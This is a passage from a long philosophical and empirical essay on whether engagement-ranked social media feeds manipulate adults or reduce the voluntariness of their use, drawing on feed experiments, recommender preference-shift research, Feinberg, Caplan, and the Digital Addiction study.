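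A libertarian can fairly point out that the overall rating was small but positive, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the feed mostly shows people things they do not want. Critics can reply that a system built on so much personal data ought to beat a plain list of recent tweets by more than that.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted. Because it was made from people's answers, this feed was bound to match them better. Its tweets were also less angry and less partisan, but mainly because people had screened out tweets from the other political side, so giving people what they ask for can narrow what they see. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, and their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole.

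*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) reports an experiment that changed the feed people used. Participants loaded about 709 more tweets with the algorithmic timeline than with the chronological one, and they liked, commented and retweeted about 20 more times. Their engagement with news tweets did not differ significantly between the two. The order of a feed therefore affects how much people use it, even when the account and site stay the same.

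Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 X users about nineteen basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared each person's "For You" feed with the feed of accounts they had chosen to follow. X was more likely to promote posts into "For You" if they conflicted with the user's values than if they agreed with them. Replies seem to be part of the reason. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, replies made up only 6.8% of interactions but had an outsized effect on the feed.

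This fits the published weights, under which a reply counts ten times as much as a like. But people can want to read posts that conflict with their values. A pacifist may want to read what generals think, and a feed that never challenged her would have its own faults. The finding shows that engagement is a poor measure of people's values, which differ slightly from what they would choose to read.

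*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews about what participants wanted. Participants preferred the new feed 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. Other participants, who set out their wishes through a structured manual method, split almost evenly between the resulting feed and the baseline. So the benefit depends on how the company asks, and a settings page full of sliders may achieve very little.

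Kim and colleagues asked twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 to assemble a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants found their own feeds more satisfying than one that maximised engagement, and the news sources in them were more reliable. But the researchers had excluded four volunteers whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so the study can't show how often the two differ. The participants were also judging their own work, on an imaginary person's behalf.

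Together, these experiments are good evidence that ranking by engagement increases use and produces a different feed from ranking by what people say they want. The difference looks large for political and angry material and small for the rest.

### How a feed could gain by changing its users

So far the woman's preferences have stayed fixed while the software tried to guess them. But a feed can also change what she likes, as a friend or a good teacher can, and under some kinds of training, changing her preferences can raise the score.

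Suppose she likes woodworking videos and watches them for 20 minutes a day. The app has few of them, so she will never watch them for longer. It has an endless supply of celebrity gossip, which bores her at first. If the app shows her gossip, she will watch for only 10 minutes a day for the first 20 days, but by then she will have acquired the taste and will watch for 40 minutes a day. A system trained to maximise today's viewing will show her woodworking. Over 100 days, however, woodworking produces 2,000 minutes of viewing and gossip produces 3,400 (200 in the first 20 days and 3,200 in the next 80). A system trained to maximise the 100-day total will show her gossip if it has enough data to detect the pattern, even if no engineer thought of this strategy.

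Predictability can have the same effect, because a system that earns more from people whose reactions it can forecast also earns more when people become easier to forecast. Tristan Harris made this a central charge against the industry in 2020, when he told Wiblin that "the machines profit by making human beings more and more predictable". He presented it as something platforms already do. Researchers have since worked out how it could happen, which is a weaker claim.

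*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for companies to detect whether a new recommender would shift users' preferences before they release it. The method represents a user's preferences at a given time as a list of numbers, and each item as another list. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the item's value to that user. Nobody can observe the preferences directly, so the researchers train a model on records of what past users were shown and what they chose. The model infers the preferences that would best explain those choices, given an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The company can then simulate how users' preferences would change under the proposed recommender.

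Carroll and colleagues judge changes in a user's preferences without trying to define a bad shift. They use two reference points that they consider fairly safe: the preferences the user started with, and those she would have developed if the system had shown her items at random. They train the recommender to choose items that score well by her current preferences and by both references. A system that turned a woodworker into a gossip fan would lose points, because gossip would score poorly by her original preferences.

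They compared a short-sighted system, which maximises immediate engagement, with two systems trained on long-run engagement, one of which also had the penalty. The table shows the total value of the items that simulated users chose, judged in each of the three ways.

| System | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
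| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system produced the most engagement, but the content it showed people had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty mostly fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, to below the short-sighted system's level, so a company that relies on advertising would have a strong reason not to adopt it.

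All of these results come from simulation. The users were computer models whose preferences followed a theory from economics, and the researchers built the environment so that a long-run system would gain by shifting those preferences. They acknowledge this, and add that nobody had yet measured how often harmful shifts happen in practice. The experiment shows that the incentive can exist and that a penalty can counter it, but it does not estimate how strongly any real feed changes its users.

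Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to the choice of reference points because people often welcome a change in their tastes. One of the two dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, so a recommender that taught him to enjoy them would help him. The penalty would treat this much like a change he hated. They argue that a system must learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, and could ask for consent before changing their tastes. This is closer to what autonomy requires, but Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might learn to shift the meta-preferences too.

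### Evidence from working platforms

The best evidence that a real feed can have lasting effects comes from an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026. They assigned about 5,000 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, according to Fabio Giglietto's notes on the paper. People who moved to the algorithmic feed used X more, followed different accounts and changed some of their political views. Moving people the other way had little effect on their views or on whom they followed, Nature Asia reports. According to Giglietto's notes, this is because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, whose posts kept appearing after it was switched off.

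This change in real people outlasted the ranking that caused it. It also weakens the idea that a chronological feed shows what users chose for themselves, since the algorithm may have introduced them to the accounts they follow. But the experiment does not show that X's system shifted people because doing so was profitable. The change could be a side effect of showing posts that got reactions.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a socially useful purpose. The recommender learned from users' responses and changed what it showed them, so engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that much of the lasting change was in the recommender's model of the users. This makes preference shifts harder to measure, because a person whose feed has changed will behave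 differently even if her tastes are the same.

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for signs of the predictability incentive in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. His measure, Barrier-to-Exit, adds up the ratings a reader gives in a category, such as thrillers, between showing unusually strong interest in it and unusually weak interest. A higher total is meant to indicate that the reader had to do more to signal a change of taste. The measure rose significantly over the twenty years. However, it covers only 50,626 heavy raters whose preferences had changed, and Rystrøm had no record of what Amazon recommended to them. Readers' tastes may have become harder to change for reasons unrelated to the software.

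Companies can train their systems for long-run results. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta that improved recommendations using reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its results over time. X's published formula, by contrast, scores each post by the reactions predicted for that post. The claim that feeds change people in order to keep them using the platform is therefore plausible and well supported in theory, but nobody has shown it for a particular platform.

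### Gordon's reply

In *Social Media's Algorithms Aren't Really Controlling You* (Mises Wire, 2021), the libertarian philosopher David Gordon answers a book by the American senator Josh Hawley, who had argued that technology companies use their data to predict and manipulate what people do. Gordon thinks critics misunderstand prediction, because a correct prediction does not take away anyone's choice. He predicts that his readers will not smash their computer screens, and he will almost certainly be right, but each of them could do so. He also argues that algorithms work from preferences people already have, so a company that uses them is offering people things it has good reason to think they want.

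The first point is correct. If the software predicts a 90% chance that the woman will watch the next video, she can still close the app, and the prediction is then one of the 10% that fail. Many of a feed's predictions also have low probabilities. A post can rank high because it has a one-in-fifty chance of getting a reply, and that forecast clearly doesn't force anyone to reply.

But Gordon's example leaves out that a feed uses its predictions to decide what to show next. A man who predicts that his colleague will eat a biscuit has done nothing to her. If he puts an open tin on her desk every afternoon at the time she is most likely to give in, she still chooses, but he has influenced the choice. The experiment with 709 extra tweets shows that the order of a feed influences people in this way. Gordon has refuted the view that prediction removes freedom, but a more careful critic does not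 need to hold it.

His second point is partly right, because personalisation often helps people find what they were looking for. *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* (Withrow and Weissmann, 2025), a paper from the free-market R Street Institute, gives the examples of Spotify suggesting new artists and AllTrails matching walkers to nearby trails. The slightly higher ratings for engagement-ranked tweets in the Twitter audit also support his point.

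The mechanism causes two difficulties for the libertarian case. Gordon writes that "the algorithms don't create the data on which they are based", but after the first few sessions the data consist largely of reactions to items the system selected. If it shows the woman twenty arguments and she comments on four, her comments provide accurate information about her, but only from the sample she was shown. The *Nature* experiment suggests that this process can also change whom people follow and what they think.

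The other difficulty is that people's existing preferences conflict. The woman wants to watch the drivers argue, but she also wants to mend her tap and be asleep by eleven. A feed that shows her the argument gives her something she wants, as Gordon says, but the weights determine which of her wishes it serves. His argument works better for product advertising, which he mostly discusses. A purchase costs money and usually involves some thought, so it is better evidence of a considered preference than a few seconds looking at a post.

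### Neutrality, the platform's aims and manipulation

Critics often conflate the claims that the feed is not neutral, that it serves the platform's aims, and that it manipulates people, but each claim needs its own evidence.

A neutral channel does not favour any message for its content or for the reactions it is likely to produce. A telephone network is close to neutral because it connects a call about a funeral the same way as one about a football match. A chronological feed is also fairly neutral, although it gives more space to people who post often. The formula alone shows that an engagement-ranked feed is not neutral. Someone at X decided that a reply should count ten times as much as a like, and a different decision would have produced different feeds for millions of people.

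Because the feed isn't neutral, the company is partly responsible for what the feed promotes and can't defend itself by saying that it only passes messages on. This doesn't settle whether the law should treat ranking as the company's own speech. Neutrality also isn't always desirable. Withrow and Weissmann point out that a trail app would work less well if it were forbidden to use people's location, and few users would want a feed with no spam filter.

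The second claim is also well supported. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention they can sell to advertisers. The essay concludes that feeds are "optimized to be good for advertisers first and users second". The published code suggests that users fare somewhat better than this, since it limits repetition and lowers the score of posts a user would probably dismiss. Those features also help the company, because annoyed users leave, but users still benefit from them. Serving the company's aims is a problem for the user only where their interests conflict, such as when she would rather be asleep than scrolling.

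The third claim does not follow from the first two. A newspaper editor chooses front-page stories partly to sell papers, and a bookseller puts the novels she expects to sell on the table by the door. Neither is a neutral channel and both want money, but we don't normally say they manipulate their customers. If selecting things for profit were manipulation, nearly every shop and magazine would be guilty of it, and the charge would give no reason to treat feeds differently.

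A feed is personalised, unlike a front page or a novel, and this gives the company more influence than an editor has. But a librarian who remembers what each visitor borrowed and uses that to recommend the next book also personalises, and most visitors are grateful to her. To show that the feed manipulates the woman, a critic has to point to how it influences her, for example by exploiting a weakness or by keeping her from noticing what is happening.

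## Test whether the adult's use is voluntary

A soft paternalist may cut the woman's hour short only if her staying was not voluntary enough to count as her own choice. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. A perfectly voluntary choice would come from a competent adult who is calm, rested, fully informed, and free from coercion and manipulation. Ignorance, compulsion and impaired judgement, whether from drink, exhaustion or rage, make a choice less voluntary.

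Hardly any choice is perfectly voluntary, so Feinberg asked whether a choice is voluntary enough. In his view, the more probable, serious and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. If a man is about to put cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry, a friend may tell him but should not grab his arm. If he is about to put arsenic on his eggs, she should stop him and find out whether he knows what it is.

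Feinberg did not raise the standard of voluntariness merely because other people thought a choice foolish. He considered it unreasonable to smoke or to leave a seat belt unfastened, but thought perfectly rational people do both. An official who demands extra proof of voluntariness because she thinks the pleasure isn't worth the risk is substituting her own values for the chooser's, as a hard paternalist does.

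### Was the hour voluntary enough?

The woman with the video app is a competent adult, and nobody threatened her. Whether the feed manipulated her is a separate question. She did not know how the software chose her videos, but her ignorance made the choice less voluntary only if knowing more would have changed it. Feinberg took this distinction between choosing in ignorance and choosing because of ignorance from Aristotle.

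She may also have been tired, and she probably let each new video run on impulse. Both make her choice less voluntary. But she lost fifty minutes and a little sleep, so the standard for voluntariness is low, and her choice meets it.

It is harder to say that her use is voluntary if she does the same every night for five years. Each video takes only a few minutes, so a low standard of voluntariness is enough for each choice to continue. But the lost sleep adds up to a more serious harm, which she may never have considered as a whole. Feinberg imagined someone who knows heroin is addictive but wrongly believes he can stay at a steady dose. That person has not voluntarily accepted the risk, because he is mistaken about what the first dose will lead to. The comparable mistake with an app would be greatly misjudging how much one will use it.

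Her regret the next morning matters less on this account than critics might expect. As the philosopher Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg judged the quality of a choice as it stood when the person made it. Young people may take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it, and their choice can still be voluntary. Regret may suggest that something was wrong with a choice, but it cannot make a voluntary choice involuntary.

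Arneson rejects Feinberg's absolute ban on hard paternalism. He thinks a slight interference with a voluntary choice can be right when the person stands to gain enormously, and he cites a seat-belt law as a paternalistic rule that limits self-determination very little. A daily cap on video interferes more than a seat-belt law and protects most people from less harm. Feinberg's ban covered only criminal prohibitions, and he accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking.

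Charles Foster, a legal scholar at Oxford, takes a much stricter view of consent in *Social Media, Informed Consent, and the Harm Principle* (2025). He applies a test doctors use to decide whether a patient can consent to treatment. The patient must be able to express a choice, understand the relevant facts, believe that they apply to her, and weigh the likely outcomes. Foster argues that many or most social media users fail this test. But he focuses on teenagers, and extends his conclusion to adults because he sees no reason to think the ethical consequences differ much. The presumption of liberty requires evidence about adults, especially for a claim that most of them lack the capacity to make an everyday decision.

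### Heavy use as a preference

Economists distinguish between what people cannot do and what they do not want to do. A man may have no Ferrari because he can't afford one, which is a constraint, or because he would rather spend the money on something else, which is a preference. The economist Bryan Caplan applied this distinction to psychiatry in *The economics of Szasz* (2006), arguing that most mental illnesses are best understood as extreme preferences.

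Caplan proposed a test, which he repeats in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*. If pointing a gun at an alcoholic makes him stop drinking, he was able to stop all along. A later summary of the debate on Econlib, an economics website, applies the test to food. A diabetic cannot normalise his insulin at gunpoint, but someone with an overeating disorder can put down the doughnut. Caplan was not writing about apps, but his argument readily applies to them. The woman would have closed the app at once if someone had threatened her, so on his view she stayed because she preferred to.

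Caplan accepts that people can dislike their own preferences. In a 2019 post on Econlib, he bets that many alcoholics would press a button to remove their craving. He calls this wish a meta-preference, but he regards conflict between preferences and meta-preferences as ordinary and not a sign of illness, because almost everyone would like to be more patient or less lazy.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks Caplan's test classifies too much as preference. In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), he recalls a form of shingles that made him itch badly. He would have stopped scratching at gunpoint, so by the test shingles gave him a new preference for scratching. Someone with a migraine would likewise go into a bright, noisy room to avoid death. Alexander prefers to distinguish goals, which people endorse, from urges, which they wish they did not have.

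He illustrates how an urge can defeat a goal by giving each a strength. An alcoholic wants to stay sober and look after his family with a strength of 100, and to drink with a strength of 200, so he drinks. A drug reduces the urge to 180. A support group, therapy, a warning from his boss, a bet on his own sobriety and a book about self-control together raise the goal to 190, and he stops. A threat at gunpoint would have made him stop at once, but he never faced one. What he would do at gunpoint is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is for him to stop in his actual life.

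Caplan had answered an earlier version of this objection a few days before. He conceded that some cases are hard to classify but thought them few, and he denied that remorse is a sign of illness. He gave the example of Judas, who betrayed Jesus, felt guilty and hanged himself, yet nobody concludes that he was sick. The two were still arguing in 2023, when Alexander denied in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness* that he had come to agree with Caplan.

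Caplan's test is a good reply to the claim that heavy users literally cannot stop, but it does not show that their use is voluntary. A pedestrian who hands his wallet to a robber would have kept it if somebody had threatened his child for giving it up. He passes the test, but he did not give up the wallet voluntarily. Alexander's distinction captures more of what matters, though an outsider can't use it to work out which of the woman's wishes is the goal and which is the urge. Alexander also draws a fairly libertarian conclusion from it, that society should help people pursue their own goals as they understand them.

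Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) offers another argument that heavy use reflects a preference. In their theory, using a product today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and she knows this. She takes up the habit because she expects the pleasure to outweigh the later harm. The theory makes a testable prediction. If she learns that the product will become more expensive next month, she should start cutting down now, since a weaker habit will make it easier to use less then.

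### Wanting to want something else

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought the conflict that Caplan considers ordinary was central to freedom of the will. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants the craving not to move him, so when he takes it he acts against a will he regards as his own. A willing addict has the same craving and is content with it. Frankfurt's third figure, the wanton, has cravings but does not care which of them he acts on.

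The woman's hour could fit any of these descriptions, and her screen-time record would look the same in each case. If she wanted another video after forty minutes and also wanted not to want it, she resembled the unwilling addict. If she first objected the next morning, she may have been willing at the time. Or she may have had no opinion about whether she wanted to want another video, which is probably true of many people.

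Second-order desires also may not be a person's own in any deeper sense. Someone may wish she did not enjoy cookery contests, but only because her sister sneers at them. A considered preference is supposed to survive reflection, and a wish like this might not.

On a third reading, the woman still thought ten minutes was right but failed to stick to it. Feinberg was puzzled by such weakness of will because it can seem fully voluntary. He thought forcing a weak-willed person to act sensibly would infringe his autonomy. But the person could ask others in advance to restrain him, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

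### Paying people to use their phones less

Economists say someone has a self-control problem when how much she uses a product differs from how much she would choose to use it if deciding in advance. Researchers can measure this difference without finding out which desires she endorses. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured it with a randomised experiment in *Digital Addiction*.

In spring 2020 the researchers recruited American adults aged 18 to 64 through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not reveal the subject of the study. Participants installed an Android app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The final sample of 1,933 people spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these at the start, including 44 minutes of general web browsing, which the researchers count as social media use.

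A randomly chosen quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, up to $150. They learned of the payment three weeks before it began.

Separately, the researchers gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so users could not raise a limit once they reached it. Some could instead request extra time and get it immediately, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and the rest could not get extra time at all. The surveys encouraged participants to set limits that matched their ideal use. Participants were not paid to do so, but 89% set a limit that would have reduced their earlier use.

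| What the researchers measured | Result, in minutes a day | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Use during the payment | 56 less (39%) | Response to a price |
| Use in the two three-week periods after it ended | 19 less, then 12 less | Habit |
| Use shortly before it began | About 2 less | Planning ahead for the habit |
| Use with self-set limits, over twelve weeks | 22 less (16%) | Self-control problems |
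| Predictions by people with neither payment nor limits | About 6 too low | Unawareness of those problems |

The first result supports Caplan. People gave up well over a third of their use for $2.50 an hour, so they were able to stop, and they cannot have valued much of that time highly. The second result shows that use is habit-forming, since people kept using less after the payments ended.

The third counts against Becker and Murphy. Fully forward-looking users would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the payment began, but the actual cut was only about 12% of that. Participants understood the habit, since they correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments stopped, but they barely acted on this knowledge.

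### How the researchers reached 31%

The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, but Allcott and colleagues attribute 48 minutes to self-control problems. The difference comes from habit. In their model each person has a habit stock, s, which grows with use, x, and fades over time:

next period's s = ρ(s + x)

A lower ρ means the habit fades faster. The model also includes temptation, γ, which is how much more an hour of use seems worth in the moment than the person thought beforehand.

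The payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. At that rate, a charge of about $1.09 an hour would have reduced use by the same amount, so temptation was worth about $1.09 an hour if the limits removed all of it.

The researchers then estimated the strength of the habit from how gradually the payment's effect faded. One extra minute a day over three weeks adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 0.10 in the three after that. With later periods included, these additions total about 0.49. A person permanently free of temptation would use the apps 24.3 minutes less, which would weaken her habit and reduce her use again. The total reduction is 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes, which is 31% of 153.

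About half of the 48 minutes is therefore a projection. The effect of the limits shrank slightly over the twelve weeks, which does not fit that projection, because the effect should have grown if habits weaken as people use less. People also spent roughly half of the time saved by the limits on other apps on the same phone. But many people extended their limits, so the limits probably did not remove all temptation, and the true figure could be higher. Weighting the sample to look more like the American population also raised the estimate.

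The study took place in the first months of the pandemic, before short-video feeds were as widespread as they are now. In *Digital addiction*, a brief for policymakers, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) repeat the estimate and acknowledge that newer features may have changed the problem.

The estimate also means that people would have chosen about two thirds of their use in advance. Allcott and colleagues put the average cost of the rest at roughly 22 cents a day. By Feinberg's standard, a choice need not be very voluntary when the loss is that small, although some people may lose much more than the average.

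### What the spread means for a uniform rule

The 48 minutes is an average, and the effect varies widely among participants. According to the brief, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants (26% in the original paper) and more than 60 minutes for 32%. They add more than 100 minutes for 13%.

Suppose a law cut everyone's use of these apps by 48 minutes a day. People in the first group would lose at least 38 minutes they would have chosen in advance. Those in the second would still use the apps at least 12 minutes more than they wanted. Although the cut would be right on average, it would be badly wrong for more than half of the people it covered.

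A cap on total time would fit people no better. An official cannot tell from a viewer's total how much of that time she wanted to spend, as Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge implies. Allcott and colleagues conclude that tools that let people choose how much help they get may suit this problem better than a broad, uniform rule.

The researchers estimated the spread from how tightly people set their limits. Someone with a serious problem she did not recognise might have set a loose limit, and the model would then have underestimated her problem. A supporter of uniform rules could object that self-chosen tools miss such people, and the objection would be stronger if many adults were badly mistaken about their own use.

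### Do people know how addicted they are?

Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, argues in *Addiction and Liberty* (2023) that addiction is itself a loss of liberty, because it restrains the mind as a locked door restrains the body. He wants American courts to recognise a constitutional right to freedom from addiction. Users could not enforce this right directly against a company, but it would strengthen the government's case for regulating companies. To show the scale of the problem, he cites a survey in which 47% of mobile phone users said they were addicted to their phones.

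People may use the word "addiction" too freely. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found that 18% of the American Instagram users they studied considered themselves at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. In a second study, encouraging users to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less able to control it. Anderson and Wood think that most frequent use is better described as habit. If they are right, campaigners who call ordinary use addiction could make it harder for people to cut down.

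The result also depends on where researchers set the threshold. In the *Digital Addiction* survey, 41% of participants said they often or always experienced at least one sign of more severe addiction. Those signs included using the phone to procrastinate, which many people do without being addicted.

Participants did, however, slightly underestimate how many minutes they would use the apps. Those with neither payment nor limits expected to use them about 4% less than they did, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. Allcott and colleagues calculate that people underestimate temptation by about a quarter. People can overestimate their addiction and still underestimate their use, since someone can regularly stay longer than she planned without any clinical symptoms.

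With an average error of 4%, these adults are unlike Feinberg's heroin user, who is badly wrong about where his habit will lead. But they had used the apps for some time and could see a recent figure, so we can learn little from their predictions about what a new user expects when she installs an app.

### Why should the planner outrank the person on the sofa?

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman question whether a gap between plans and behaviour is a mistake. In *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), which Caplan quotes in a review on Econlib, they defend "inclusive rationality", meaning purposeful behaviour based on a person's own preferences and beliefs, within the limits of her circumstances and her mind. A person can be rational in this sense even if her preferences conflict, change over time or depend on the situation. The woman planned on ten minutes before she knew what the app would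 show her. Perhaps she saw that the videos were good and changed her mind.

Many economists side with the planning self, which decides in advance, over the acting self, which decides in the moment. Rizzo and Whitman question this preference. People give up nothing when they answer a survey, and their answers may only repeat what society approves of. Regret is biased because it usually comes when the pleasure has ended and the bad consequences remain. The woman judges her evening when she is tired and the enjoyment is over. Rizzo and Whitman add that dying people often regret not having lived more spontaneously. The planning self can also be unwise, as in anorexia, where it refuses food and dominates an acting self that might want to eat.

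Their challenge applies to the 31% figure. Allcott and colleagues treat what people would choose in advance as the standard and temptation as a departure from it. Someone who put more trust in what people choose in the moment could accept all of the study's measurements and conclude instead that people plan too little enjoyment for themselves.

People's willingness to pay for limits answers part of the challenge, because it is stronger evidence than what they say they want. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limit tool for three weeks, and 58% would give up at least something. Most people in the experiment also used a commitment tool when someone offered it and helped them set it up. This is a reply to Caplan, who says that if people really were divided between "multiple selves", stickK, a website that helps people commit to their goals, would be a technology giant.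 Caplan's remark still fairly describes ordinary demand, since few people use the limits already on their phones. Allcott and colleagues blame this partly on menus that make the tools hard to find.

Rizzo and Whitman would reply that buying a limit shows only what the planning self wants. Answering them requires evidence of what people do when the acting self can object, and the experiment provides some. Only about 4% of participants permanently opted out of the limits, and in the last three weeks 78% still had limits tight enough to bind. If always obeyed, the limits people set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but the actual reduction was 22 minutes, mainly because they kept granting themselves more time. They seem to have wanted a limit that they could sometimes break, which fits inclusive rationality rather well.

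The waiting times could provide a better test. If people who had to wait two minutes extended their limits much less often than people who could do so at once, many wishes to continue must have been very brief. A wish that lasts through a twenty-minute wait deserves more weight. Allcott and colleagues are analysing these data with two other economists.

Researchers could also interrupt some sessions at random, let others run on, and ask everyone the next evening whether they wished they had watched more or less. If most of the people who were interrupted were glad and most of those who continued were sorry, it would be harder to dismiss regret as the complaint of whoever bears the consequences. If both groups had regrets, Rizzo and Whitman's doubts would look justified.

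Even strong results of this kind would justify different measures for different people. Someone who pays for a limit has decided that her plans should sometimes override her impulses, and enforcing the limit respects her choice, as Odysseus's crew respected his. The 42% who would give up nothing to keep the tool have made no such decision. Some of them may have a problem they don't recognise, but others may be content with how they spend their evenings.

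## Test whether the influence is manipulation

In Feinberg's sense, a perfectly voluntary choice is free of manipulation, so if the feed manipulated the woman, her hour was less voluntary than it looked. Philosophers agree that Iago manipulates Othello when he plants a handkerchief to make Othello believe his wife is unfaithful. They have not agreed on a definition that explains why, and feeds count as manipulative under some proposed definitions but not others. A platform's critics and its lawyers can therefore each usually find a definition that supports their side. It is safer to describe what the platform does before choosing one.

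### Five practices

The woman's video app has autoplay and ranks videos by her predicted watch time. When she browses the list of videos, infinite scroll loads more before she reaches the bottom. She has a 112-day streak.

Suppose she also pays a monthly fee to avoid advertisements. Subscribing took two taps. To cancel, she has to open the settings, find a pale grey link beneath a list of special offers, and turn down two discounts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such obstacles "sludge", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as deliberately making an action harder than necessary to discourage people from taking it.

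Most accounts of manipulation require some kind of intention, so we will assume for now that the company intends these effects. Whether a system without intentions can manipulate anyone is a separate question.

### Covert influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily detect it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Subliminal advertising would be a perfect example if it worked as well as people imagine. Susser and colleagues think that a cafeteria plausibly manipulates its customers when it puts healthier food at eye level, because it relies on a bias the customers do not notice. They add that this might still be justified.

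This definition explains why people feel "played" when they discover someone has manipulated them. A person can allow for an influence when she decides only if she knows about it.

However, some manipulation seems to be completely open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin. Wilson, a recovering alcoholic, is competing with Adams for a promotion. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he makes no secret of wanting her to relapse. She relapses, and Adams gets the job. He seems to have manipulated her without hiding anything. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who tempt others openly have usually tried and failed to conceal their strategy. That may often be true, but Adams never tried to conceal his.

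### Interference with reasons

Adams left Wilson with every reason she had for staying sober but made it harder for her to act on them. Several philosophers define manipulation in roughly this way. Gorin describes it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Jason Hanna suggests that it makes a person's deliberation worse by non-rational means. According to Massimo Renzo, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

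Hanna's condition avoids a problem with the simpler view that all non-rational influence is manipulation. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may influence a smoker non-rationally, but it can also help him take seriously a danger he already knew about.

Helpful manipulation is harder to explain on these accounts. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend plays on her pride to keep her away. He has manipulated her, but he has helped her do what she had most reason to do. Renzo can reply that she stayed away for the wrong reason. This saves his definition but makes it very broad, because people often do sensible things for poor reasons. If a man practises Spanish every day only to protect his streak, then on Renzo's account whoever designed the streak may have manipulated him, even though the practice is worthwhile.

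These accounts also depend on which of a person's reasons count. The feed interfered with the woman's reasons if they are the ones she would give the next morning, but it may have served them if they include her enjoyment at the time. Rizzo and Whitman's dispute with other economists about the planning self and the acting self therefore applies here too, and a definition of manipulation cannot settle it.

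### Trickery and pressure

In 1996, Robert Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of their ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should go to whatever is most relevant to her choice. Anne Barnhill defines manipulation similarly but adds that the result is typically not in the person's interest. Iago is a clear example under both definitions, since he gives Othello false beliefs and makes him groundlessly jealous.

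The ideal of attention matters most for feeds. If the woman ought to be thinking about sleep, a feed that shows her two drivers arguing draws her attention to something less relevant. But a good novel does the same at midnight. Under Noggle's 1996 version, most novelists are not manipulators, because a manipulator must himself regard the state he produces as faulty. Nor is an engineer who sincerely believes that the argument is worth watching, even if he is wrong. Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which the engineer would be a manipulator. But then somebody other than the viewer has to decide what she should have been paying attention to, and a libertarian will ask who that is.

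A teenager who nags his father for a new phone manipulates him without trickery. The father believes nothing false, and his irritation is reasonable. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described this kind of manipulation in their 1986 book on informed consent, in which someone applies pressure short of coercion. In their example, a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced that he should take it, but he gives in because refusing would be awkward and he wants to stay on good terms with her.

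Defining manipulation as pressure leaves out Iago, who manipulates Othello without pressuring him. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure think it is only one form of manipulation. A more serious problem is that much pressure is innocent. A shop that ends its sale on Sunday pressures its customers without manipulating them. Joel Rudinow's 1978 account would probably not count the shop as manipulative, because he thought pressure was manipulative only when someone directed it at a supposed weakness in the other person.

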